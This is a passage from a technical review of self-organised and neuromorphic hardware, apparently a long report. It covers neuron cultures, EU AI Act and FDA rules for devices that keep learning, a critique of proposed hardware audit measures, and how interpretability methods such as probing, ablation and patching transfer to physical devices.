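CNQX and APV each block one type of receptor for glutamate, the chemical that most excitatory synapses use, and KYNA blocks glutamate transmission more broadly. Applying these drugs is like ablating one kind of connection throughout the culture. Their effects show that the lingering rhythm depends on neurons signalling to each other, but do not show which neurons form the circuit.

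The team then stained some cultures to identify the cell types. Before stimulation, about 82% of the active neurons were excitatory, which means they make other neurons more likely to fire. Of the neurons that kept the rhythm afterwards, about 74% were inhibitory, which means they make other neurons less likely to fire. This result is more specific than any from DishBrain, although it comes from only three samples.

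A harder test used pairs of pulses 160 milliseconds apart, repeated every 460 milliseconds. A neural network trained to recognise the pattern detected it far more often after stimulation than before. The overlap between the neurons that fired at the short interval and those that fired at the long one fell from 73% in spontaneous activity to 44% after stimulation, which suggests that different neurons retained different parts of the pattern.

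Stimulation also made the cultures more active overall, and more active neurons produce more gaps of many lengths. Counting gaps that match rhythms the team had not imposed would show how much of the increase was specific to the imposed rhythm. The recordings cover only about a minute after stimulation, so they can't show whether the cultures stored the rhythm long term. The cultures also had no task, so the experiment couldn't show whether they used the retained rhythm.

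### Tools and costs of living tissue

Neuroscientists can use stains and dyes to sort the parts of a network by type and follow many of them individually, which nanowire researchers have no way to do. Genetic methods also give neuroscientists control over what goes into a culture. Kagan and colleagues made some of their human neurons by switching on a single gene, NGN2, which produces mostly excitatory cells. Another of their cell lines carried a gene for a green fluorescent protein. Niewinski and colleagues cite animal experiments that traced a memory to particular neurons and implanted a false one. Implanting a memory resembles activation patching because it tests whether a pattern of activity causes a behaviour.

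Drugs are easier to apply but less precise. The DishBrain team says a main reason for building the system was to study how drugs and genetic changes affect neurons in real time. Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* announced tests with medicines and alcohol, and *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) mentions work on organoids that uses drugs to alter synapses. If a drug stopped a culture from improving at Pong, researchers would still have to check whether it had simply made the neurons less active.

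Some of these tools also end the experiment. To stain a culture for cell types, Niewinski and colleagues had to preserve it in a chemical that kills the cells. They could match the stain to earlier recordings but couldn't test the same neurons again. Bright light can also harm living cells, which limited how fast the camera could record.

Cultures are hard to keep alive. DishBrain's cells needed fresh nutrients every two days and did not tolerate sessions longer than about an hour and a half. Neurons can also move across the chip, so an electrode may later record different cells. Chong says confining them in tiny wells joined by channels gives more control, though the company had not yet offered this to its cloud users.

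No two cultures have the same wiring, even when they come from the same cell line, and nobody can copy a trained culture's learned state into another dish. A culture may also lose what it has learned between sessions. Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one session to the next, and their cultures seemed to relearn Pong each time. An inspector would therefore have to retest a culture in each session.

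## Proposals to regulate hardware that learns after deployment

A regulator who approves a product relies largely on tests and documents from before it went on sale. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that this approach fails for neuromorphic hardware in three ways. Limits on computation miss chips that do little conventional arithmetic. An inspection of a model's weights goes out of date if the chip keeps changing them. Records of training data are incomplete if the device goes on learning from its surroundings.

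The proposals mainly concern chips that run spiking neural networks, in which units exchange brief pulses. These chips are easier to oversee than a nanowire mesh because engineers design them. The argument is somewhat convincing about weights and more convincing about data, but its evidence about computation is weak. It also does not account for European rules written for systems that keep learning.

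### What a compute threshold counts

Regulators use the amount of computation as a rough guide to how capable a model is. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. Providers of models with these capabilities have extra duties, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

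Kashif and colleagues say that spiking chips escape such thresholds because they compute only when a spike arrives, and spikes have no agreed conversion into floating-point operations. Their main evidence is a comparison between Nvidia's H100 GPU and IBM's NorthPole chip, with figures taken from *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024).

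| | Nvidia H100, one card | IBM NorthPole, 16 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in progress at once | 1 | 28 |
| Power | 700 watts | 672 watts |
| Tokens per second | 406 | 28,356 |
| Time per token for each text | 2.46 milliseconds | 0.99 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second per watt | 0.58 | 42.19 |

The last row gives NorthPole a 73-fold advantage, but the H100 was generating one text at a time while NorthPole was generating 28. A GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step and can use each fetch for many texts, so generating only one wastes much of its capacity. If the H100 could generate 28 texts at once, each as fast as one alone, which is optimistic, it would reach about 16 tokens per second per watt and NorthPole's advantage would shrink to 2.6-fold. Kashif and colleagues chose the H100's quickest setting, so the comparison is reasonable for a user who wants the fastest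 possible reply, but it is a poor measure of the chips' efficiency at full load.

NorthPole is also a poor example of computing with spikes. In this test it ran an ordinary language model with 3 billion weights, using 4-bit whole numbers. Its operations are easy to count, and *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, 2025) gives a total of 115 × 10¹⁵ per second for a 288-card system. A model of this size needs roughly 6 billion operations per token on any chip, because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Kashif and colleagues suggest that NorthPole performs about a hundred times fewer operations than the H100, which is hard to reconcile with this per-token estimate.

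A more serious problem is that all these figures concern inference, the use of a finished model, while the EU threshold counts operations used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 3 billion weights would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Moving a finished model from an H100 to NorthPole changes how efficiently it runs but not how many operations its training took.

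The objection would matter more for a large system that learned through spikes or currents in its own hardware. Its training might involve so few floating-point operations that it would fall below the threshold. But the Act also lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other criteria, and requires it to update the thresholds when necessary, for example because hardware has become more efficient. None of the nanowire, dopant or resistor networks built so far comes close to being a general-purpose model.

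The compute threshold is also largely irrelevant to the medical devices and vehicles that most worry Kashif and colleagues. The Act has a separate category of "high-risk" systems, based on their purpose, so a chip used in a high-risk product is not exempt even if it performs little computation.

Several other measures cited in the paper had lapsed or lost their force by the time it appeared. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order, which required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and not enforce the AI diffusion framework, a set of export controls. The paper lists Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among binding laws, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The US risk management framework that the paper analyses is voluntary, so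 the EU's Act is the main binding law left to test the argument against.

### Reading the weights of a learning chip

Kashif and colleagues argue that learning on the chip makes weights inherently difficult to record, freeze or reproduce, and cite a paper on Intel's Loihi chip. But Loihi and its successor, Loihi 2, are both digital. According to the technical profile *Loihi 2*, the newer chip holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses (the weighted connections between them), with weights of at most 32 bits. A snapshot of every weight would therefore take at most 480 megabytes.

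Software can also locate individual connections. On a support forum for Nengo, a tool for building neural networks, the thread *Nengo `Connection`s mapped to Loihi H/W* includes code that finds a connection on Loihi by its chip, core and index. In another thread, *Probe weights with Loihi simulator*, a user wants to record weights during a run, but the reply is that this isn't possible because "we haven't implemented a way to get the weights off the chip each timestep". The obstacle is missing software, which is much easier to fix than a mesh with no addresses. An inspector would still need the maker to provide the software.

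On-chip learning is optional. Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing* describes a learning engine that changes Loihi 2's synapses in real time. The network in its demonstration, however, which predicts steering angles from dashboard images, learned on an ordinary processor before engineers copied it to the chip. NorthPole's models also learn off the chip. An auditor can examine fixed weights like these much as they would examine the weights of a software network.

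When learning is on, a snapshot of the chip's weights soon goes out of date, and replaying the same inputs may not reproduce it exactly. According to a summary in the catalogue of TIB, a German science library, the Brian2Loihi emulator reproduces the overall statistics of learning, but individual weights differ slightly because of stochastic rounding, in which the chip rounds numbers up or down at random. An auditor could use the emulator to study typical behaviour, but would need a snapshot from the chip itself to know the weights behind a particular decision.

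Analogue devices vary widely in how much of their internal state can be read. Researchers can measure every gate voltage in the Pennsylvania group's transistor circuit, but they cannot measure every junction in a nanowire network with any instrument. The internal state of some neuromorphic hardware is therefore inaccessible, as Kashif and colleagues say, but they are wrong to treat this as a property of the whole class. They avoid this mistake in one of their recommendations, which is to classify hardware by whether its weights are static, keep learning or exist as analogue states, and to adjust the risk assessment accordingly.

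They also overstate what the AI Act demands. They cite Article 13 as requiring technical documentation of a system's architecture, training and internal logic. The duty to keep technical documentation is in Article 11 of the amended text, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output properly. Neither article requires weights to stay fixed.

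### Records of what a device learned from

According to Kashif and colleagues, continuous learning makes it virtually impossible to separate and audit a device's training data. They cite the NorthPole paper as their source on continuous learning, which is a poor choice because NorthPole runs models trained elsewhere. The problem is real for devices that do learn in use, but its severity depends on the device.

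A simple sensor's data is easy to store. A heart monitor that takes 250 readings a second, at two bytes each, produces about 43 megabytes a day. Keeping all the readings would create a detailed medical record that the patient may not want anyone to hold. A microphone or camera would produce far more data and record bystanders, who may not know that the device is learning from them. Even a complete record would not be enough to reconstruct what an analogue device had learned.

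Article 10 of the Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This works when the maker chooses the data beforehand. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's adjustable parameters, and input data as data from which the system produces an output. In a heart monitor that learns in use, each heartbeat is both training data and input data, and the maker can't check in advance whether a patient's future heartbeats will be representative. This difficulty is the strongest part of Kashif and colleagues' argument.

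### European duties for systems that keep learning

The AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A learning chip or a nanowire sensor could fit this definition. It is less clear whether a dish of living neurons counts as machine-based, although the electronics around it do.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after deployment to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a heart monitor learns a patient's normal rhythm from every reading it has not flagged. If it misses an irregular rhythm once, it will learn to treat that rhythm as normal and become more likely to miss it again. Its maker could reduce the risk by letting it learn only from readings that a doctor has confirmed. Nolte,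 Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions, so makers may still be unsure how much protection is enough.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and Article 43(4) requires another after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Changes through continued learning don't count if the maker determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered them.

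The maker of a heart monitor might specify that the device will adjust its alarm threshold to each patient, but only between 100 and 130 beats per minute, and will still detect at least 95% of dangerous rhythms. Learning within those limits would not require a new assessment. If the detection rate later drifted down to 80%, the exemption would not cover the change.

Kashif and colleagues conclude that on-chip learning makes audit and certification "obsolete", but they do not discuss this exemption. It works well for a digital chip, because software can keep each weight within its permitted range. Nobody can set such a limit on individual junctions in a nanowire mesh. A maker could fix the readout layer or limit the voltages applied to the mesh, but would otherwise have to specify changes in terms of performance. A specification of performance alone might not satisfy the exemption, which refers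 to changes to "the high-risk AI system and its performance". Someone would also have to keep testing the device to check that it still met the specification.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, including those that could signal a substantial modification. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that, where appropriate, people can bring a system to "a halt in a safe state". Halting a nanowire device could destroy evidence, because the network's short-term memory would fade. An investigator would then have to rely on signals the device had already logged.

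These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it probably would not cover most of the experimental devices built so far, even after those dates.

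### Changes approved in advance by the FDA

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the agency reviews both together. The FDA's current guidance for software that uses AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Changes that follow an authorised plan do not need a new marketing submission.

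A predetermined change control plan is more demanding than a list of permitted changes because it includes a method for validating them. For example, a manufacturer could retrain a heart monitor's software every month, test the new version on stored recordings, and install it only if it performs at least as well as the old one. The FDA's 2023 draft also covered changes that software makes automatically, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Draft Predetermined Change Control Plan for Machine-Learning-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

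A digital learning chip could follow a similar procedure by making changes in a spare copy of its weights, testing the copy, and switching over only if the copy passed. A nanowire mesh has no spare copy, and each signal may change the mesh as soon as it arrives, so nobody can test a change before the device uses it. The guidance also may not cover changes in a junction's physical conductance, because it is about "device software functions". Even for software it offers limited certainty, since the FDA labelled its December 2024 version "nonbinding recommendations".

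### Counting the weights that change

To monitor learning in use, Kashif and colleagues propose a measure called the weight-change ratio:

WTR = ΔW_flags / W_total.

Kashif and colleagues say that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever the learning rule changes a synapse. The number of synapses changed during a set period (ΔW_flags) can then be divided by the total number of synapses (W_total). If 2,000 of a chip's 1,000,000 synapses change, the ratio is 0.2%. A low, steady ratio suggests that the network is mostly frozen, while a sudden rise could mean that it is adapting to new conditions or that someone has tampered with it. An operator could restrict the device automatically after such a rise. The maker never has to reveal the weights, which may be a trade secret.

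The ratio measures what share of the weights change but not how much each change matters. Suppose an alarm sounds when a signal multiplied by its weight exceeds 1. The signal is 1 during an emergency and the weight is 1.2, so the alarm works. If learning reduces that weight to 0.8, the alarm will never sound, but the ratio is only one in a million.

| What happens to 1,000,000 synapses | Ratio | Likely effect |
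|---|---|---|
| 2,000 change very slightly | 0.2% | Little or none |
| Only the alarm's synapse changes, from 1.2 to 0.8 | 0.0001% | The alarm stops working |
| A different 2,000 change in each of 500 periods | 0.2% every time | Every weight has changed |

The last row shows that a network can have a steady ratio without being nearly frozen. An attacker who knew the limit could also stay within it while gradually replacing the network's behaviour. Cumulative counts and comparisons with the original weights would help detect slow changes, but they would not show whether a single change mattered.

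A better measure would weight each change by its effect on the output. If g_i is the rate at which the output changes with weight i, and Δw_i is the change in that weight, the sum of |g_i Δw_i| gives a rough estimate of the greatest possible effect of small changes. In the alarm example, g_i is 1 for the product during an emergency and Δw_i is −0.4, so this change alone contributes 0.4, enough to lower the product from 1.2 to 0.8, which is below the threshold. But g_i depends on the input. If the inspector tested the chip only with ordinary readings, when the alarm's signal is 0, g_i would also be 0 and the measure would miss this change. The inspector would therefore need readable weights and well-chosen test inputs, so the measure would lose some of the simplicity that makes the original ratio attractive.

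A nanowire junction cannot supply even the simple ratio. It has no counter or learning circuit to flag an update, and its conductance may drift without a distinct update event. The number of junctions can also change as wires break and reconnect, so W_total is not fixed. Repeated tomography could show only roughly how much of a mesh had changed. The self-training resistor circuits are more promising because each edge already has an update circuit to which an engineer could add a counter.

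### Energy reports and ceilings

Kashif and colleagues also propose that regulators require makers of low-power AI chips to publish the energy used per answer on a standard benchmark. Their proposal builds on NeuroBench, a set of benchmarks developed by universities and companies to measure energy and speed as well as accuracy. By their figures, Loihi 2 uses 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while a GPU uses 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much.

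Such figures are useful to buyers and can help expose exaggerated efficiency claims, provided the tests use comparable settings, but they are of little use for judging risk. In the NorthPole comparison, the H100 used about 1.7 joules per token and NorthPole used about 0.024, although both chips ran essentially the same language model. A regulator who used energy as a measure of capability would rate that model about 70 times lower on NorthPole.

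They also suggest building a ceiling on energy use into the hardware. This could limit how much work a device does, but a medical sensor that stopped raising the alarm would probably use less energy than before, so the ceiling would not catch the failure. For a nanowire network, a ceiling on voltage would be more useful. A limit low enough to keep silver from migrating could largely prevent learning, though it would also prevent much of the nonlinear behaviour that makes the network useful.

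An inspector can at least easily measure the energy a mesh uses, by multiplying the voltage and current at its electrodes. An unexpected change would be a reason to look more closely.

### Logs and signed reports

A third proposal is to keep audit logs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that other software cannot alter. A common way to reveal tampering is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one used in the next entry. The enclave can sign the latest fingerprint with a secret key, so that an attacker can't hide a change by recalculating the later fingerprints.

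This protects a record after the device has made it but does not ensure that the record is complete. If the log contains only the weight-change ratio, an investigator will see a 0.0001% change but not know that it disabled the alarm. A digital chip could log fingerprints of its weights and store full snapshots elsewhere. A nanowire device could log the electrode signals and the readout weights, but these leave most of the mesh's state unknown.

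Hardware-enabled verification goes further by giving an outside inspector evidence of what a chip is running. In one version, the chip computes and signs a fingerprint of its program and weights. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. If the weights are supposed to be fixed, this would reveal the change from 1.2 to 0.8 that barely shows in the ratio. If the chip is allowed to learn, every update produces a new fingerprint, so the inspector needs another way to judge whether the new weights are acceptable.

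Most work on this kind of verification concerns the chips behind large AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies such mechanisms by feasibility, but it does not systematically cover neuromorphic hardware, for which it refers readers to Kashif and colleagues. It also leaves out how much chip area and power the mechanisms would use and how much they would add to manufacturing costs. These demands could matter more for a small sensor than for a data centre, since neuromorphic hardware is often chosen for its low power use.

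In a self-organised device, the enclave would have to sit in the conventional electronics around the mesh. It could prove that the approved readout was running and that the input voltages had stayed within their limits, but it could not fingerprint the mesh's internal state, because the electronics cannot read that state.

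## What the cases share, where they differ, and which methods carry over

How much of a device's state its electronics can read, and what else an inspector can do, differs greatly among the physical cases.

| | Evolved circuit | Silver nanowire network | Dopant network | Self-training transistor circuit | Neuron culture (DishBrain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 32 working cells | About 10⁸ junctions | Unknown; 200 dopants in one simulation | 32 edges | 800,000 to a million cells |
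| Readings | One internal signal at a time | 104 independent readings in 40 seconds | One output current | All 64 voltages | 1,024 electrodes at a time |
| Where learning sits | Substrate (configuration bits) | Readout, or the mesh in associative learning | Control voltages outside the silicon | Substrate (gate voltages) | Substrate |
| Read every value | Bits only | No | No | Yes, gate voltages to about 40 millivolts | No |
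| Read without disturbing | Sometimes | Nearly, at 10 millivolts | Unknown inside the silicon | Yes | Spikes yes, but staining kills the cells |
| Freeze | Yes, at a steady temperature | No | Mostly, with some drift | Briefly, because capacitors leak | No |
| Copy | Bits yes, behaviour roughly | No | No | Promising in simulation | No |
| Repeat a run exactly | Output yes, internal signals unknown | No | To within noise | To within noise | No |
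| Change one value alone | One cell, but neighbours may respond | Only in simulation | One control voltage, nothing inside | One edge, but other voltages shift | No; drugs affect a whole type of synapse |

The transistor circuit gives two readings for every edge, the neuron culture one for every 800 to 1,000 cells, and the nanowire network one for about every 960,000 junctions. Access is best in the transistor circuit, which engineers designed most fully, but it is also one of the smallest devices, so we can't tell from these cases whether self-organisation or size is the bigger obstacle. Caravelli and colleagues consider it a strength that nanowire networks process information without anyone having to address single components, but the same property stops an inspector from reading those components.

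For an auditor, where a device stores what it has learned can matter more than how its wiring formed. A dopant network's learned state is a short list of control voltages that anyone can write down, even though nobody has mapped the silicon. The transistor circuit holds its learned state in capacitors that lose their charge, although engineers know every connection in it.

The grown devices also can't be copied, so an explanation of one may not apply to the next. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability, describes the work of interpreting models as laborious and dependent on human specialists, and suggests that knowledge gained from one model could speed up work on others. But a specialist studying two nanowire samples would have to start again with the second.

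### Probes

Probes carry over best. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, describes probing as applicable to any internal quantity that researchers can write as a vector. The voltages at a mesh's electrodes form such a vector, and the readout layer in reservoir computing is already a kind of probe. An engineer could train more readouts on the same recordings, for example to test whether a heart sensor's mesh also carries information about the patient's movements.

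In a language model, researchers compare probes layer by layer to see where a piece of information becomes easy to decode. A mesh has no layers, and a few electrodes show only roughly where the information is. Even when a probe scores well, the information may have been just as easy to decode from the input, in which case the mesh contributed nothing. The engineer should therefore train the same probe on the raw input and compare the scores.

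A probe can also stop working because the mesh has changed. If a retrained probe works, the information is still there in a different form. If it doesn't, the information may be gone, or it may no longer reach the electrodes.

### Ablation

Ablation is most informative when a small part of a system performs most of the computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) identifies a key assumption of interpretability research, that a sparse subset of the network carries out the algorithm.

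A recurrent network that plays Sokoban partly supports the assumption. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, each a grid laid over the board, and found that 59 store planned moves. For instance, a high value on one square of a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right.

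To test this, they set a channel's stored value to zero at each step and let the network recompute it from the latest observation, so the channel lost its memory but could still respond to the present. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference. The team could not find a pattern in 21 channels.

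Nanowire researchers could try a cruder version of this experiment. If they paused the input until the filaments dissolved, the mesh would lose its short-term memory but keep its wiring and any lasting traces. Comparing its outputs with and without the pause would show how much a task depends on short-term memory, though not which junctions hold it. The pause might have to last several minutes, since one network took more than 260 seconds to resemble its original state.

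Other devices allow finer ablations, such as clamping a cell, removing an edge or blocking a type of receptor. But an experimenter can't be sure in any of these devices that everything else stayed the same. In a mesh, for example, current can flow through other routes, so disabling an important junction might have little effect.

### Activation patching

Patching requires the experimenter to write values as well as read them. Taufeeque and colleagues overwrote channels to make the Sokoban agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the channels for box movements and in 53.2% with the channels for the agent's own movements, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

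Nobody can set a single junction in a nanowire mesh to a chosen conductance. An experimenter could instead feed the mesh the inputs that led up to one run, then present the test input from another. Because this replaces the whole internal state at once, it would show that past inputs affect the output, but not which part of the state is responsible.

Patching can mislead even in software. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the inserted value may not fit the rest of the network's state, that correlated variables may change together, and that several circuits may do the same job. In a mesh these problems would be common. Kirchhoff's laws make each voltage depend on those around it, so a voltage from one run generally can't coexist with the voltages from another.

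Resistor networks may allow a better physical equivalent of patching. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that many kinds of patching treat subspaces, or directions across many neurons, as the basic units of representation. The soft voltage patterns of a resistor network are such directions. Injecting currents in proportion to one pattern excites only that pattern, so an experimenter could add a chosen amount of it and observe the output. This method needs a connection at every node, which the 2023 transistor circuit has but a nanowire mesh lacks.

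Resistor networks can also make testing many parts cheaper. Full patching takes a separate run for each component, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so software researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. In a network of plain resistors, physics supplies the gradient. If a unit current enters at the input, the output voltage changes with the conductance k of edge i at the rate

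dV_out / dk_i = −(drop across i, current at the input) × (drop across i, current at the output).

Two sets of measurements are therefore enough to estimate the effect of a small change in any edge, whether the network has 16 edges or 16,000. The estimate fails for large changes, including removing the edge entirely.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A mesh with 16 electrodes would give a sparse autoencoder only 16 numbers at a time. The autoencoder could express them as a hundred features, but it couldn't distinguish between internal states that produced the same electrode readings. Even with full access to the activity, the features are not the only possible description of it, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026).

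The closest attempt with living tissue is *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to a transformer trained on recordings from the brain's visual cortex, so the features belong to the transformer and not directly to the neurons. Neural recordings lack the fixed vocabulary of language, which makes it hard to find patterns that stay consistent between sessions or subjects. A device whose state drifts would pose the same difficulty, and an inspector would have to recheck each feature's label after every change.

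Circuit tracing carries over worst. It needs the weights, the activations and a clear direction of flow, and a mesh provides none of these. The nearest replacement is the walls and corridors in resistor networks, which show how a trained network directs current. But they don't show what a signal represents at each point, which is what researchers most want to learn from a circuit in a language model.

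### Spiking networks in software

In 2023, Rager and Webster knew of nobody interpreting spiking networks. Researchers have now begun to do so, although the recent studies use simulated networks.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) looked for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees a network's answer. It used networks whose weights were limited to either {0, 1} or {−1, 0, 1}.

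1. They represent each neuron at each time step by a variable that is true if the neuron fires and false if it doesn't.
2. They write the network's behaviour as logical rules connecting these variables.
3. They start with all 784 pixels of an image as the explanation of the output.
4. They remove a pixel, and a program called a solver checks whether the remaining pixels still guarantee the same output. If they don't, the pixel goes back in.
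5. They repeat this for every pixel.

Suppose a neuron fires when at least two of its three inputs are on, and all three are on. If we ignore the third input, the first two still guarantee that the neuron fires, but if we also ignore the second, the first alone does not. The explanation is therefore that the first two inputs were on. Ignoring the first input instead of the third would have given the second and third as the explanation, so such explanations are exact but not unique.

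For networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons that distinguished the digits 1, 5 and 9, the average explanation contained 98 to 214 pixels. Finding one took 3 to 8 minutes with the faster of two solvers and 6 to 11 hours with the slower. Kar and colleagues tried SHAP too, a popular method that scores inputs without using the network's internal structure. On average, 47% of the pixels it marked as relevant had no working connection to the hidden layer.

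This kind of explanation is also a limited form of verification, because it covers every possible setting of the omitted pixels. The method requires exact whole-number weights and neurons whose stored charge doesn't leak. An inspector might adapt it to a digital chip with readable weights, but a nanowire mesh has no such weights to give the solver.

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studies a much larger network, with 11.2 million parameters, that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The researchers showed it 10,000 images for four time steps each. For each neuron, they then found the neurons in the previous layer that fired at the same moments more often than chance would predict, which they call its ensemble.

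A neuron usually stayed silent until an unusually large share of its ensemble fired together, and its chance of firing then rose steeply. The number of members that fired predicted its response almost as well as knowing exactly which ones did. In the later layers, a neuron's signal about the image was also most reliable during these rare bursts. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights, these response patterns disappeared, which suggests that learning had produced them.

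The evidence is correlational, and the researchers leave causal tests to future work. The method also needs spike recordings from thousands of neurons in each layer. In a culture with about a million cells and 1,024 electrodes, it could examine only about one in a million pairs of neurons.

Kar and colleagues marked the pixels that decided a small fixed network's output on the image itself. Kashif and colleagues argue that a heatmap of what a neuromorphic system attended to would require correlating spikes across millions of neurons, and would be "unintelligible in human time". That is too pessimistic for small fixed networks, but it may be true of a very large system that keeps learning.

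### What noise costs

A researcher working with a noisy device can't draw a conclusion from a single patched run, and has to compare averages over many runs. Suppose that disabling one part shifts the output by d standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs in each condition. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, n is about 400. At 40 seconds a run, the time of one tomography scan, the 800 runs take nearly nine hours. The device may change during that time, and the researcher could mistake the change for an effect of the disabled part.

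Choosing the condition at random before each run spreads slow drift over both conditions. But this works only if the researcher can undo the ablation quickly, which rules out cutting a wire. It also doesn't help much if each run affects the next.

A faster device makes the problem much smaller. A reading in the dopant experiments takes 5 milliseconds, so 800 runs would take 4 seconds. A DishBrain session lasts 20 minutes, so 800 runs would take 11 days without a break.

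Testing more parts also takes more runs. Testing 100 parts, with 400 runs for each and a shared set of 400 normal runs, takes 40,400 runs, or nearly 19 days at 40 seconds each. If none of the parts mattered, about five of the 100 tests would still appear significant by chance. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many runs.

### Attractors and stability

Kashif and colleagues want auditors of neuromorphic systems to analyse the whole system's dynamics instead of scoring individual features. The auditors would look for attractors, which are states or cycles of states that the system returns to after a small disturbance.

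The bottom of a valley in the mean-field landscape is a stable fixed point. This is the simplest kind of attractor, a single state in which the system does not move. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) also describes unstable fixed points, which a system leaves after a small push, and saddle points, where the outcome depends on the direction of the push.

A single unit with the update rule

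h_next = tanh(2h)

has three fixed points, at about −0.96, 0 and +0.96. Near the outer two, each step shrinks a small deviation to about a sixth of its size. Near zero, each step doubles it. A unit that starts anywhere above zero therefore ends at +0.96, and one that starts below zero ends at −0.96, so the unit stores one bit. This explains what the unit does without following any particular signal through it.

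For a larger recurrent network with update rule F and input x, researchers search for states h that minimise

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖².

A network is at a fixed point when its next state equals its present one. Researchers find these points, then calculate how small deviations from them grow or shrink in each direction. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), which describes the procedure, reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. This is encouraging for self-organised hardware, because an explanation based on fixed points might hold for two devices with different wiring. The evidence comes from fully trained software networks, though, and training doesn't shape the mesh in a typical nanowire reservoir.

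An experimenter with a physical mesh doesn't know F and can't place the mesh in a chosen state, but can hold the input constant, prepare the mesh with many different histories and record where it settles. This finds only stable states, because noise soon pushes the mesh away from unstable ones. The experimenter can still learn something about the boundary between two stable states by applying stronger and stronger pulses until one makes the mesh switch. The size of that pulse is a practical measure of the stability margin.

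### Observability

With few electrodes, an experimenter can sometimes use time in place of extra measurements. A system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from a record of its outputs. Take two hidden quantities, a and b, that decay with time constants of 1 and 2 seconds, where the instrument reads only their sum:

y(t) = a exp(−t) + b exp(−t/2).

If the reading is 3 at the start and 1.58 after one second, then a is about 1 and b is about 2. If both quantities decayed at the same rate, even a longer recording would give only a + b. Many junctions in a mesh probably decay at similar rates, and noise would soon hide the small differences between them.

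Takens' theorem is a more general result that covers nonlinear systems. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that, under suitable conditions, the theorem guarantees that researchers can reconstruct an attractor from delayed copies of a partial measurement. They would plot the voltage at one electrode against its values one moment earlier, two moments earlier and so on. The number of delays needed depends on the attractor's dimension, which may be small even if the mesh has 100 million junctions. The reconstruction preserves only the attractor's general shape and does not identify junctions. It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the recording.

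Knowing a system's equations exactly may not be enough to explain its outputs either. Munigety (2026), in *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, simulated networks of 20 masses joined by springs and trained their physical properties, including stiffness and damping. Every variable has a physical meaning, and an observer can plot the network's motion and monitor its energy. But the trained networks settled near the edge of chaos, and Munigety concludes that seeing why an input leads to a particular output is no easier in them than in any other chaotic system.

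### Testing a device that may change

Someone who can't explain a device can still test it. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n,

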